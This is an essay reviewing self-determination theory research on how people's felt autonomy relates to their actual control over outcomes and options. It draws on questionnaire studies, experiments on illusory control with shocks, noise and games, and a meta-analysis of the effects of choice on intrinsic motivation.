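# Felt autonomy and actual control in self-determination research

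## What self-determination research measures when it measures autonomy

Self-determination theory (SDT) is a theory of human motivation that the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have developed since the 1970s. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs and do better when their surroundings meet them. Competence is the need to be effective in what one does, relatedness is the need for close and caring ties, and autonomy is the need to act willingly, with a sense that one's actions are one's own. Researchers have applied the theory to schools, workplaces, health care, sport, parenting and technology. In *Self-realisation and usefulness*, a critical study of the theory, the economist Robert Sugden (2023) reports that Deci and Ryan's three best-known papers, all from 2000, had a combined total of more than 132,000 citations by November 2023.

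Self-determination theory started from an early experiment. In 1971, Deci had college students work on puzzles in three sessions, with magazines available as an alternative, and offered some of them money for solving puzzles in the second session only. In the third session, when no money was offered, those students spent less time on the puzzles than the others. Deci and Ryan took results like this as evidence that people's reasons for doing something matter as well as how strongly they are motivated, and they arranged those reasons on a scale.

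In *Building a Science of Motivated Persons*, Ryan, Deci and colleagues describe this scale, which runs from controlled to autonomous motivation. For example, a student under external regulation does her maths homework to earn a reward or avoid a punishment. Under introjected regulation she does it to escape guilt or to feel worthy, so the pressure comes from inside her. Under identified regulation she does it because she accepts that maths matters, perhaps for a career she wants. Under integrated regulation that acceptance also fits the rest of her values. With intrinsic motivation, at the autonomous end, she does it because she enjoys the problems. Researchers often group external and introjected regulation as controlled motivation and the other three as autonomous motivation.

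In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, Deci and Ryan (1987) describe autonomy as "an inner endorsement of one's actions". This differs from independence, because a person can endorse acting on someone else's advice. A patient who follows a therapist's suggestion out of deference acts intentionally but not autonomously, though the same act counts as autonomous once the patient has grasped the suggestion as their own solution. A person with anorexia who refuses food acts on a firm intention, yet experiences compulsion. Deci and Ryan reserve the word "choice" for actions that the whole person endorses, rather than using it in the everyday sense of deciding among options. This can cause confusion, since questionnaires and experiments in the same tradition often use the everyday meaning.

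Autonomy is also distinct from control over what happens. In Deci and Ryan's account, perceived control, the belief that one's action affects the outcome, is enough to make people act intentionally but not autonomously. A worker on piece rates knows exactly how her effort determines her wage, but she may still feel pressured. *Choice freedom* (Botti, Iyengar and McGill, 2022), a review of consumer research, uses the game show *Let's Make a Deal* to illustrate autonomy with little control. A contestant who freely picks one of three doors has a sense of autonomy but probably feels little control, because she doesn't know which door hides a car and which a goat.

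The game show contestant had outcome control, because choosing another door would have brought another prize, but lacked the knowledge to use it. The show's producers had control over the options, meaning that they decided what was offered, in what order and with what framing. Outcome control and control over the options together make up a person's actual control, which is a fact about the situation regardless of what anyone feels. Felt autonomy is the person's report that an action is willing, self-chosen and endorsed.

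### What the questionnaires record

Laboratory studies often use the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022), which Ryan was already using in experiments published in 1982. Researchers select the groups of statements they need from its 45 statements, and participants rate each selected statement from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true) after finishing a task. Seven of the statements concern perceived choice, including "I believe I had some choice about doing this activity" and "I did this activity because I had to". Agreement with the second counts against autonomy, so researchers subtract that rating from 8 before averaging.

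Such ratings can detect pressure. If an experimenter orders one group to begin and invites another, the gap between their averages shows whether the invitation felt freer. But the ratings cannot show whether the invited group could really have declined, or whether a participant who carefully picked her puzzles from a list would have received the same ones whatever she picked. The seven statements also combine two things that the theory separates. Some are about whether an alternative existed ("I didn't really have a choice about doing this task"), while others are about why the person acted ("I did this activity because I wanted to"). Somebody who eagerly did the only thing available would have good reason to agree with both, and would get a middling score because the two answers count in opposite directions.

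Johnmarshall Reeve, Glen Nix and Diane Hamm tested this mixture in 2003, in *Testing Models of the Experience of Self-Determination …*. They distinguished three possible ingredients of the experience: an internal locus of causality, which is the sense that the action starts with oneself; volition, the sense of acting willingly and without pressure; and perceived choice, the sense of having alternatives. In three studies they compared statistical models of how people's ratings related to one another. Internal locus and volition fitted the data as indicators of self-determination, but perceived choice, the ingredient closest to the facts of the situation, did not. A high score for perceived choice is therefore weaker evidence of felt autonomy than its frequent use would suggest, and an experimenter who adds options may raise the score without making anyone more willing. The finding is about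 patterns in answers, and people may still have excellent reasons to want real alternatives even if the sense of having them is a poor marker of the experience SDT researchers study.

*The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)* (Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues, 2020) has 24 statements about people's lives in general, eight for each need, which people rate from 1 to 5. Four of the autonomy statements are about satisfaction, such as "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want", and four are about frustration, such as "I feel pressured to do too many things". The scale measures the two separately because a person can lack satisfaction without being frustrated. For example, a child with little interest in a school task is not necessarily acting against her own will.

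People's answers to these statements are related to their well-being. In samples from Peru, China, Belgium and the United States, need satisfaction was associated with life satisfaction and vitality, and need frustration with depressive symptoms, even among people who reported no particular desire to have the needs met. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues also describe a study of poor Chinese migrant workers and of South African students living in unsafe surroundings. In both groups, need satisfaction was associated with well-being after accounting for how secure people felt, so felt autonomy matters to people whose circumstances give them little choice.

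All eight autonomy statements in the scale's English adult version contain the word "feel". The statement about decisions reflecting what one really wants comes closer to measuring endorsement than most of the laboratory items do, but respondents can rate it by comparing their decisions with their wants, without considering where either came from. Suppose a shop or an employer practises steering, meaning that it changes what people choose by how it arranges or presents the options. If the steering is smooth enough that people come to want what they were steered towards, their agreement with the statement should rise. The way a request is worded can also affect responses to the scale. In one experiment reported in the manual, adolescents read about parents who made a request in controlling, neutral or autonomy-supportive words, and the wording affected how much autonomy frustration the adolescents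 reported. The request itself, and what the adolescents could do about it, need not have differed between the versions.

Researchers have recently moved towards even shorter measures. Martela and Ryan (2024) wrote a single statement for each need and tested these in three studies in the United Kingdom and the United States, each with between 327 and 353 participants. The single statements correlated with other variables nearly as strongly as the longer scales did, and Martela and Ryan recommend them where time is very short. According to the guidance that comes with the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)*, however, subscales with several items consistently do better than single items. Even if one general rating of autonomy predicts well-being as well as four do, it gives a researcher still less chance of distinguishing willingness from the sense of having options.

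On other questionnaires, people rate the autonomy support they get from someone in charge, such as a teacher, doctor, manager or designer. Autonomy support means taking the other person's perspective, offering choice, giving reasons and avoiding pressure. *Perceived Autonomy Support* (2022) contains the Learning Climate Questionnaire, on which students rate an instructor from 1 to 7 on fifteen statements, or on six in the short form. The statements include "I feel that my instructor provides me choices and options" and "My instructor listens to how I would like to do things". *Psychometric examination of the short version of the learning climate questionnaire* evaluates the six statements on a sample of 13,570 and describes the questionnaire as the most popular measure of autonomy-supportive classrooms.

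This instrument is somewhat more factual, because it concerns another person's behaviour and a researcher can check whether students of the same instructor agree. It would readily distinguish a teacher who listens from one who barks orders, but would be less able to distinguish a teacher who listens and then lets students decide from one who listens and then does as planned. Only one of the six statements in the short form mentions options. A student who rated that statement 1 (strongly disagree) and the other five 7 (strongly agree) would give the instructor an average of 6 out of 7. That average may fairly describe a warm and attentive teacher, but it reveals very little about who sets the syllabus.

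### A theory of perceptions?

Sugden concludes from the literature that SDT is "a theory of perceptions of self-determination and not of self-determination itself". He argues that any account of real self-determination runs into the mind–body problem and the problem of free will, which empirical science has no agreed way of settling, whereas nobody disputes that people perceive themselves as choosing. He considers the restriction sensible, since it lets psychologists study the perception while leaving open whether it is true.

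Sugden criticizes Deci and Ryan for using the word "autonomy" for two things. Sometimes it means a condition in which people act, which Sugden calls self-governance. In this sense, a student has autonomy over his homework to the extent that he is free to decide what to do and when, without direction from teachers or parents. At other times it means a psychological result, the experience of volition and of acting from an integrated self. The theory holds that the condition causes the experience, so using one word for both makes it easy to infer the condition from evidence of the experience, even though a student who reports volition may have had no say over his homework.

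Ryan and colleagues describe autonomy as "more than merely a subjective phenomenon", a way of functioning that appears in physiology, brain activity and behaviour as well as in experience. They point to laboratory experiments, brain studies, longitudinal research and interventions, but add that researchers have often assessed motives through self-reports because the theory is concerned with the person's own perspective. Other studies follow naturally occurring conditions, for example by having children record each day how their parents, siblings and teachers treat them.

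The experiments deserve particular weight because the experimenter sets some feature of the situation and often measures what people do afterwards. Deci and Ryan review dozens of them. Students who solved interesting puzzles to avoid an unpleasant noise showed less interest in the puzzles later than students who had worked without the threat. Deadlines, video surveillance and the prospect of evaluation had similar effects, even when the evaluation turned out to be positive, while an opportunity to choose tended to have the opposite effect. The usual measure was whether people went back to the activity when they were free to do something else. This behaviour correlated moderately with people's reports of interest or enjoyment, at .42 in one study and .44 in another, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The notes to the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* therefore advise researchers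 to look for agreement between behaviour and self-report before they claim to have measured intrinsic motivation. The evidence for SDT thus goes beyond questionnaires, but researchers mostly measure autonomy itself, as distinct from its causes and effects, by asking people.

The way Deci and Ryan classify events is another reason the experiments do not quite close the gap between felt autonomy and actual control. They hold that a deadline or a reward affects behaviour through its "functional significance", the meaning the person gives it, rather than directly. They then use an event's average effect on intrinsic motivation as one criterion for classifying it as autonomy-supportive or controlling. This is a reasonable way to find out how people tend to experience deadlines, but it would not identify a surveillance camera that nobody notices as controlling. Such a camera presumably leaves interest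 in the task intact, even though it gives the person behind it as much information as a visible one. Brain and physiological measures have the same limitation. They may well establish that willing engagement is a real state, distinct from acting under pressure, but they do not show whether the willingness rested on true beliefs about the situation.

Sugden's sentence is thus too sweeping about the methods but roughly right about what they study. SDT researchers manipulate real conditions and record real behaviour. They define the autonomy that links these conditions to behaviour by the person's stance towards the action, and the definition doesn't include control over outcomes or options.

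### Ryan and Deci's answer: reflective endorsement

Ryan and Deci addressed the problem of illusion in *Self-Regulation and the Problem of Human Autonomy* (2006), well before Sugden wrote. They concede that people sometimes have a sense of agency when their control over events is illusory, as with Ouija boards and divining rods. But they reply that such illusions mostly concern control over outcomes and do not affect the autonomy of the action. A dowser who walks across a field with a forked stick is wrong about what makes the stick dip, but he may still be walking there gladly, for reasons he accepts, whether or not there is water underground.

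In self-determination theory, a person with only one option can take it autonomously if they truly endorse it, and a person with many options may feel no autonomy at all. This agrees with what Reeve, Nix and Hamm had found about perceived choice, and with common experience. A parent getting up at night for a sick child seldom weighs alternatives and seldom feels coerced. Under the theory, then, removing options does not in itself reduce a person's autonomy, but it does if the person is unwilling to do what remains.

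Ryan and Deci accept that influences outside awareness can compromise autonomy, so they do not treat it as whatever the person feels it to be. In a passage that Sugden quotes, they apply a test of reflective endorsement to two people who act without deliberating. A driver shifts gear automatically as the sound of the engine changes. Her action is autonomous if, "were she to consider it reflectively, she would wholly endorse the action". A man who is committed to saving for retirement buys a useless product because an advertisement has primed him to. His action is controlled, because on reflection he would recognise that the purchase conflicts with his values.

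The standard is more demanding than anything in the questionnaires. At the till, the man in the shop might well have agreed that he had some choice and was doing what he wanted. By Ryan and Deci's account, he would have been reporting felt autonomy about a controlled action. Even within the theory, therefore, a high rating does not prove autonomy, and researchers who want to apply the full standard need evidence of what people would think on reflection.

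### Endorsement by someone who does not know the cause

Whether a person's endorsement of an action shows autonomy may depend on how much he knows about what led him to act. Suppose the advertisement instead primes the same man to open a retirement account, and he does so with as little thought as he gave to the useless purchase. When asked, he endorses the action because he believes in saving. If the test is only whether the action fits his values, he acted autonomously, and the hidden prompt was harmless or even helpful. If the test requires him to consider how he came to act, his endorsement does not settle the matter, because he wrongly supposed he had reached the decision by himself.

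Only the more demanding reading serves Ryan and Deci's purpose. They grant that hidden prompts can compromise autonomy, and a person can't consider a prompt he doesn't know about. His approval shows that the account suits him, but not that he accepts having been primed to choose it. If he learned about the priming, he might keep the account and still object to the method. That objection concerns Kantian respect, the demand that others treat a person's own reasoning as having authority over their choices. A sounder test is whether he still approves of the action after he is told what prompted it and thinks about that.

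Sugden raises an objection that also bears on this version. In a realistic telling, he points out, the man sees the advertisement, knows what it is, and consciously decides to buy. He is unaware only of the psychological process by which the picture raised his desire. Nearly everyone is in that position nearly all the time. For example, people who choose a snack for a stated time on a future day are more likely to pick a filling one if they are hungry when they choose, and few of them could say that hunger affected their choice. Such influences are present in all dealings between people, and Sugden thinks that treating them as alien to the true self alienates people from their own psychology.

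Sugden is right that ignorance of a cause cannot be enough to defeat autonomy, since no action would then count as autonomous. But the test does not have to imply that. It is whether a person still approves of her choice after learning what caused it, and very often she will. She probably won't mind learning that she chose the flapjack because she was hungry at the time, but she might think again if she learned that the vending company had moved the fruit out of sight that morning to sell more flapjacks. Both facts explain her choice, but the second involves someone else's purpose and control over her options, and Sugden's argument does little to distinguish the two. His argument is stronger against the idea of a single reflective self that decides whether to approve. If wants vary with context, second thoughts may too, and a person who is asked again after lunch may disown what she endorsed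 before it.

Ryan and Deci's wording refers to what a person *would* endorse, which is hypothetical. A researcher can turn it into an observation by disclosing the influence and asking again, but the new answer is another self-report. Some people will defend what they did to avoid looking foolish. Others will be annoyed at the deception and rate everything lower, including an action they still think was right. Asking separately about the action and the influence helps in interpreting a drop in ratings after disclosure. The second answer is still better evidence than the first, because the person now knows about the influence.

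### Three questions for the cases

Botti and colleagues observe that research on choice has focused on people who have it, and they call for more work on what happens when consumers misjudge how much freedom they or others have. Experiments and real institutions already provide many such situations, and the same three questions apply to each.

Findings about felt autonomy depend on the instrument used. Ratings of perceived choice, willingness and how well a teacher listens measure different things, and Reeve, Nix and Hamm's results are a reason not to substitute one for another. Perceived control differs from all three, since a person can be confident of affecting an outcome and still feel pushed.

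A questionnaire cannot establish whether people controlled the outcome, the options, both or neither. To find out, a researcher has to examine the design of the experiment or the rules of the institution, and compare what happened with what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. The game-show contestant controlled the outcome, though blindly, and had no control over the options. A resident whose committee lists the activities that management picks from has some control over the options but little over the outcome.

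Researchers can observe reflective endorsement by testing whether people still feel autonomous after learning how the situation was arranged. This means asking the same people about the same action a second time, once they know. If nobody told them, even a high first rating doesn't show whether the feeling would have lasted.

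## Believing in control that is not there: shocks and an effort game

An experimenter can separate perceived control from actual control by giving two groups the same outcome and persuading only one group that it is producing that outcome. Geer, Davison and Gatchel (1970) did this with electric shocks in *Reduction of Stress in Humans Through Nonveridical Perceived Control of Aversive Stimulation*. In the first half of the session, forty male undergraduates each received a series of painful six-second shocks and pressed a switch as soon as each one began, as part of a reaction-time task. The experimenters then told half the men that they could shorten the remaining shocks by reacting faster, and told the other half only that the remaining shocks would be shorter. All the remaining shocks lasted three seconds, however quickly the men pressed.

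The experimenters recorded skin conductance, a rough index of arousal that rises as the sweat glands become more active. The men who thought their speed mattered had fewer spontaneous responses and smaller responses when a shock began. Both groups expected shorter shocks and got them, and neither had any outcome control, so these factors cannot explain the difference.

The men had little chance of discovering the deception. A man who had been told that pressing quickly would shorten the shocks then received shocks half as long as before, every time. To test the claim, he would have had to press slowly on purpose and accept what he thought was the risk of a longer shock.

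### A stop button left unused

Around the time of the shock study, David Glass and Jerome Singer ran noise experiments that people often cite alongside it. Perlmuter and Monty (1978), in *The Importance of Perceived Control*, describe one in which everyone heard unpleasant noise and one group had a button that would end it. The experimenters encouraged this group not to press the button, explaining that they were measuring how the body adapts to noise. Both groups adapted equally well physically, but afterwards the people without a button made fewer attempts at a set of puzzles, several of which had no solution, and did worse at proofreading.

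The people with the button correctly believed that they could stop the noise. They had outcome control but did not use it. The men in the shock experiment, by contrast, were wrong about what would have happened if they had pressed more slowly. Perlmuter and Monty, following the psychologist Herbert Lefcourt, nevertheless call the feeling produced by the button an illusion of control.

Whether the button works matters most to someone who can no longer stand the noise, since she would discover a disconnected button just when she needed it. Until somebody presses, though, the two buttons feel the same, and a disconnected one would presumably have helped just as much with the puzzles. The experiment is good evidence that believing one can stop a noise has benefits, but it does not show whether the belief has to be true. Also, a person who leaves the button alone because a researcher asked her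 to may feel in control of the noise but under some pressure from the researcher.

### Choosing between equally hard tasks

Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017), in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, tested whether a false sense of control also makes people work better. They ran four experiments, each with 33 to 36 students, using a video game in which players shot aliens. Players charged their blasters by pressing a key rapidly. A low-effort blaster needed 11 to 20 presses and a high-effort one 21 to 30, within a time limit adjusted to the player's speed.

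On some trials players had a real choice between a low-effort and a high-effort blaster. On others they had an illusory choice between two blasters that required the same effort and differed only slightly in colour. On the remaining trials they got a single blaster. The researchers didn't explain what the colours meant, and they kept the two effort ranges close together so that players might assume their choices helped. They measured how often players charged a blaster in time and, on a seven-point scale, how much players' liking for each blaster changed over the game.

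Experiment 1 gave people no choices and established that effort mattered to them. Average liking for low-effort blasters rose from 4.08 to 5.32, while liking for high-effort ones fell from 4.67 to 2.82. The success rates in the other three experiments were as follows.

| Experiment and effort level | Real choice | Illusory choice | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, low effort | not offered | 94.2% | 95.0% |
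| Experiment 3, low effort | not offered | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Experiment 3, high effort | not offered | 96.2% | 95.3% |
| Experiment 4, low effort | 96.2% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| Experiment 4, high effort | 95.7% | 95.5% | 93.6% |

In Experiment 2, the illusory choice made no significant difference to success, and liking fell by about 0.4 points whether or not players had chosen. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues thought players might care more about choosing if they could see that some blasters took more effort than others, so they included both effort levels in Experiment 3. Players again preferred the easier blasters and did better with them, but the illusory choice affected neither liking nor success.

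Experiment 4 mixed real choices in with the illusory ones. Liking again did not depend on choice, and success did not differ significantly across the three kinds of trial (p = .79). The researchers then left out the real-choice trials and compared illusory choice with no choice, as they had in Experiment 3. In this comparison, players succeeded more often with an illusory choice (p = .015). The difference was significant for high-effort blasters but not for low-effort ones.

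Sullivan-Toole and colleagues conclude that real control may be necessary to motivate people when a task takes effort, and that occasional real choices can make illusory ones motivating too. They had sensible reasons for the narrower analysis. Players seldom picked a high-effort blaster when they could avoid it, so the real-choice trials contained more easy work than the others. Both kinds of choice also used the same set of blasters, so players may not have been able to tell them apart. Still, the result comes from a second analysis of the data, after the first had found no effect. The gain was also small. With high-effort blasters, illusory choice was associated with a success rate 1.9 percentage points higher in Experiment 4, compared with 0.9 in Experiment 3, where the difference counted as no effect. This is weak evidence that real choices changed how players responded to the illusory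 ones.

If the effect is real, it supports a slightly different conclusion from the one in the paper's abstract. Players did no better on trials where they actually controlled the effort than on trials where they only seemed to. The benefit would then come from a belief in control, which real choices had made plausible and which players extended to choices that did nothing. An organisation could exploit such a belief by offering a few real choices among many that have no effect.

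Perlmuter and Monty had found that the benefit of choosing spread in a similar way when people memorised pairs of words. People learned a word to go with each of twelve prompts, and chose all, some or none of the words themselves. By the fourth test, people who had chosen all twelve got 8.90 right on average, and people who had chosen none got 7.15. Those who had chosen only the first three got 7.95, and they did better on the assigned words as well as on the ones they had chosen. Choosing only the last three did not help. The choices did determine what people had to learn, so the benefit spread without any deception.

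Another of Perlmuter and Monty's ideas fits the game less well. They argue that a choice gives a sense of control only if the options are about equally attractive. Choosing between a silver pencil and a gold-plated one takes some deciding, while choosing between a silver pencil and a wooden one takes hardly any. In their experiment, people who had picked between two familiar words later recalled 88% of them, against 64% for people who had picked familiar words over unfamiliar ones. By this reasoning, two equally hard blasters should have given players more sense of control than an easy one and a hard one. But the choice between shades of blaster affected almost nothing, whereas picking "river" over "tulip" determines which word a person will study. Perhaps the options must be similarly appealing but also differ in a way that people can care about.

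### Finding out that an action does nothing

People can keep a false belief in control only if events don't contradict it. In the shock experiment, every trial was consistent with what the experimenters had said. In the game, nobody told players that choosing would help, and they had dozens of trials to notice that both blasters on offer took the same amount of work. The large changes in liking show that they did learn which colours were hard. Users may take longer to notice that a software setting does nothing if they never compare the results with it on and off.

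However, the researchers did not ask players how much control they felt they had. Players may have realised that the illusory choices were empty, or they may have believed in them and worked no harder. They also had plenty of real control in the game, because whether a blaster fired depended on how fast they pressed, even on trials with no choice. Choosing the blaster therefore had little to add, whereas the men taking shocks had no other control to rely on.

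Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, told 130 people that pressing the right key would end bursts of shock and noise. This was true for 50 of them. For the other 80, the keys did nothing, and the researchers based the length of each burst on the average for people whose keys worked. This is a version of a yoked design, in which people without control receive the outcomes produced by matched people with control. The researchers timed the task so that the shocks usually continued for a while after these 80 people pressed a key, which gave them a fair chance of noticing that the keys did nothing.

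Many people did notice that their keys were useless. When Meier and colleagues grouped participants by how their ratings of control changed over 45 trials, 52.5% of those with useless keys fell into a group whose ratings stayed low. The other 47.5% continued to perceive some control. People with low ratings felt more helpless than the others and their mood became more depressed, even after the researchers accounted for whether their keys worked. Working keys also reduced helplessness but did not significantly affect depressed mood.

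The researchers did not assign anyone to believe or disbelieve that they had control, so we cannot conclude that the illusion protected the people who kept it. People who were already becoming discouraged may have rated their control lower for that reason. The low group also endured slightly longer bursts, averaging 9.30 seconds against 9.04 in the group with steady medium ratings. The researchers also tried to instil confidence more directly by falsely telling half of those with useless keys that they ranked in the top tenth for coping with difficult events, but this changed neither their confidence nor how they felt afterwards.

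An earlier version of the task gave less clear evidence of learning. *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans* (Meine, Schüler and colleagues, 2020) found that people whose responses had no effect rated their control lower, but ratings fell over the trials across the whole sample, including among people who did have control. Some of the decline may therefore reflect weariness with an unpleasant procedure rather than learning that the keys had no effect.

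Frequent success can instead sustain the illusion of control. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020) had 70 adults try to light a bulb by choosing between two buttons, neither of which affected it. The bulb lit on 70%, 50% or 30% of trials, depending on the group, and people who saw it light more often believed they had more control. Everyone then played for money at a 50% success rate, with payments that shrank over time. The three groups lasted an average of 169, 159 and 148 trials, respectively, out of a possible 200, and people who had rated their control higher lasted longer.

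These results count against any general claim that illusory control does not motivate people. In a second experiment with 99 men, those who had often seen the bulb light up stayed about 18 rounds longer in a contest rigged against them, and tended to leave with less money. But their ratings of control did not explain the extra persistence, and a run of successes may have made them expect to win.

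Finding out that somebody has overruled one's choice seems to be worse than having had no choice. In another of Perlmuter and Monty's word experiments, people who chose the words they wanted and then had to learn different ones learned more slowly than people who had never chosen. When the researchers left a day between the choice and the substitution, the harm disappeared and some benefit of choosing returned. People also learned better than the no-choice group when they knew from the start that the list was fixed and merely said which words they would have picked, so a choice can still have some benefit when people know it has no effect.

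### Relief from threat and willingness to work

The shock experiment and the game also measured different things. A man who believes he can shorten a shock finds it less threatening, and he may be calmer without performing any better. Success in the game required fast pressing, and players who believe they chose their own weapon have no obvious reason to press faster. Lighting the bulb required only one button press per trial, so persisting took little effort.

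Control does not always calm the body, even under threat. Weinstein, Quigley and Mordkoff (2002), in *Influence of control and physical effort on cardiovascular reactivity*, report that in most of the studies they reviewed, people who had control over something unpleasant showed larger cardiovascular responses than people who did not. Control in these studies often meant performing a task to keep the unpleasant event away, which took effort. By contrast, Perlmuter and Monty describe a shock-avoidance experiment in which college-age men merely chose when to take their rest breaks, and their blood pressure fell more than it did when the experimenter chose. Skin conductance alone is therefore too narrow a measure to show that believing in control reduces stress in general.

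Small samples limit both the shock study and the effort game. Geer, Davison and Gatchel had twenty men in each group. Meier and colleagues found that women perceived less control than men did, and that control reduced negative feelings only in women, so results from an all-male sample may not hold for women. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues compared each player across conditions, which gives a small sample more statistical power, but players succeeded on about 19 trials in 20 in every condition. That left little room for improvement, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit of illusory choice.

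### What these experiments leave open about autonomy

These researchers all measured perceived control, or effects that they attributed to it, rather than felt autonomy. A man who is certain that his speed shortens the shock may still feel forced to press the switch.

The shock experiment therefore can't show that a deception satisfies the need for autonomy, and Sullivan-Toole and colleagues' results can't show that the need requires real control. The researchers say they studied intrinsic motivation, but they inferred it from liking and success and did not test whether players went back to the game unprompted. A player could charge every blaster on time without wanting to play again.

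## Small choices in puzzles, classrooms and motor learning

Zuckerman, Porac and colleagues (1978), in *On the Importance of Self-Determination for Intrinsically-Motivated Behavior*, tested whether choosing a task makes people more willing to continue it unprompted. In each pair of participants, one person chose three of six puzzles and decided how long to spend on each. The other had to work on the same puzzles for the same times. In a free period afterwards, the choosers spent longer on puzzles than their partners did. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, put the difference at 0.48 standard deviations. If the times followed a bell curve, the average chooser would have spent longer on puzzles than about 68% of the people without a choice.

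In this yoked design, partners got the same puzzles as the choosers, so the choosers can't have kept going merely because their puzzles were more appealing in general. They may still have kept going because the puzzles suited their own tastes better. Someone who likes number puzzles could pick them, while her partner got them whether he liked them or not.

The choosers had real outcome control, since a different pick would have given them a different puzzle. The researchers kept most of the control over the options. They selected the six puzzles and set how many each person should take, and nobody could choose another activity until the free period.

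In experiments published a year earlier, Swann and Pittman offered children a more doubtful choice. The researchers wanted the children to draw, but told them they could choose among several games. An experimenter pointed out that the child was already sitting in front of the drawing game and could just play that one, though the choice was entirely up to the child. Other children simply had to draw. The researchers recorded whether children went back to drawing when they were free to do something else.

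The two experiments had opposite results, according to Patall and colleagues' figures. In the first, among 20 children who received no reward, those with the supposed choice were more likely to return to drawing, by 1.53 standard deviations. In the second, with 26 children, they were less likely to, by 1.04. The children without a choice in the first experiment knew that the experimenter had denied them other games, while those in the second did not know there were any. An invitation to choose may therefore seem motivating only when compared with an open refusal, though with so few children, chance could explain much of the reversal. Patall and colleagues cite this work as evidence that even trivial choices can be motivating, but only the first experiment supports that.

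### Forty-one studies of choice

Patall and colleagues combined 41 studies from the United States and Canada, dated 1974 to 2004, in which researchers gave some people a choice about a task and then measured intrinsic motivation. On average, having a choice raised motivation by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.46) under a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. A fixed-effect model, which assumes that the true effect is the same in every study, gave 0.30 (0.25 to 0.35). The results varied much more than sampling error would produce, so the random-effects model is the better guide, and the averages below come from it unless stated otherwise.

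The effect was about the same whether researchers timed how long people spent on the task in a free period (or noted whether they returned to it) or asked how much they had enjoyed it. Choice had a larger effect on how competent people felt, at 0.59. Its effect on what they later remembered or could do was only 0.10, which Patall and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. They did not analyse felt autonomy as an outcome, so these averages are consistent with self-determination theory's claim that choice motivates people by making them feel autonomous, but do not test it.

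The effect of choice depended on how researchers offered it. It averaged 0.63 when people made two to four choices, compared with 0.23 for a single choice and 0.45 for five or more. The benefit disappeared when researchers also gave people a reward unrelated to the choice. The effect averaged 0.51 in yoked studies, but only 0.20 in studies where researchers pressed people towards one option or where one option was plainly more attractive. Children appeared to benefit more (0.55) than adults (0.31), though the difference was not significant.

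Patall and colleagues separated choices that could affect how well a task teaches from choices that could not. In an example of the second kind, children playing a maths game picked their own icon and made up names for themselves and their opponents.

| What people chose | Samples | Average effect on intrinsic motivation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature irrelevant to learning, such as an icon | 8 | 0.61 | 0.29 to 0.94 |
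| A reward | 3 | 0.34 | −0.03 to 0.71 |
| A feature relevant to learning, such as which foreign words to study | 9 | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.51 |
| A version of the task | 8 | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| An activity | 11 | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.35 |

Two of the eight samples with irrelevant choices came from aerobics classes. People rated pieces of music, and the researchers told them that the class music would reflect everyone's ratings, so each person had only slight control over the playlist. A comparison group exercised to the same music. The people who had given ratings reported more interest or enjoyment, by 0.98 standard deviations in a study of 34 people and 0.44 in another of 60.

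### Whether an icon really beats a task

If these averages are right, and choice does work through autonomy, then felt autonomy is easy to raise. A teacher can let a child name her character without changing the syllabus, the problems or the marking. Self-determination researchers had instead expected people to gain most from choices that reflect their values or govern how they work. If students benefit more from choosing icons than from choosing assignments, a school has little practical reason to give up any control over the assignments.

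But the ranking is less secure than it looks, because the differences between types of choice were significant in the fixed-effect model but not in the random-effects model (p = .23). The number of choices also varied. People chose or rated between four and fourteen things in the eight samples with irrelevant choices, but made a single choice in the eleven samples where they picked an activity, so the ranking may reflect the number of choices. Patall and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the type of choice from the effects of the number of choices or the use of yoking.

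They also left publication status out of that check. Seven of the eight samples with irrelevant choices come from journal articles, compared with four of the eleven where people chose an activity. Across the meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.46 in published studies and 0.26 in dissertations and other unpublished work. Some of the apparent advantage of irrelevant choices could therefore be due to more of those samples coming from published studies.

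A comparison within one experiment avoids most of these problems. In the paper that questioned perceived choice as a marker of self-determination, Reeve, Nix and Hamm also gave one group a choice between versions of a task and another group the same choice plus control over their pace. Compared with people who had no choice, the first group gained 0.19 and the second 1.04. Each comparison included only 44 people, and the researchers didn't test irrelevant choices. Still, the result favours the older view that people gain more from running their own work than from choosing from a list. Zuckerman and colleagues had also combined the two, letting people choose puzzles and divide up their time, so their experiment is poor evidence for small choices alone.

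Patall and colleagues suggest that trivial choices may work well because they take little effort. They draw on the theory of ego depletion, according to which choosing and self-control use up a limited supply of mental energy. McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) recount in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* that a later replication by many laboratories, with 2,141 people, found an effect close to zero, though defenders of the theory dispute it. Even if choosing doesn't use up mental energy, people may find hard choices a nuisance, so a weaker version of the explanation remains plausible.

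The benefit may instead come from how the comparison group is treated. A pupil who has to write a particular essay can assume the teacher has a reason. If the teacher also dictates the colour of her pen, she may see no reason for it and resent the order. The experiments would then be measuring the harm of petty orders, and a teacher who never mentioned pens would do as well as one who offered a choice of them. The fixed-effect model gives this some support, since choice had a larger effect against groups that researchers had openly refused a choice (0.43) than against groups that were just given an assignment (0.28). In the random-effects model, however, the two effects were nearly equal (0.42 and 0.43).

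Alternatively, the choices may have mattered to the people making them. The name of a game character is irrelevant to arithmetic, but a ten-year-old may care a lot about it and enjoy seeing what she chose on the screen. She then has outcome control over something that matters to her, even if adults consider it unimportant.

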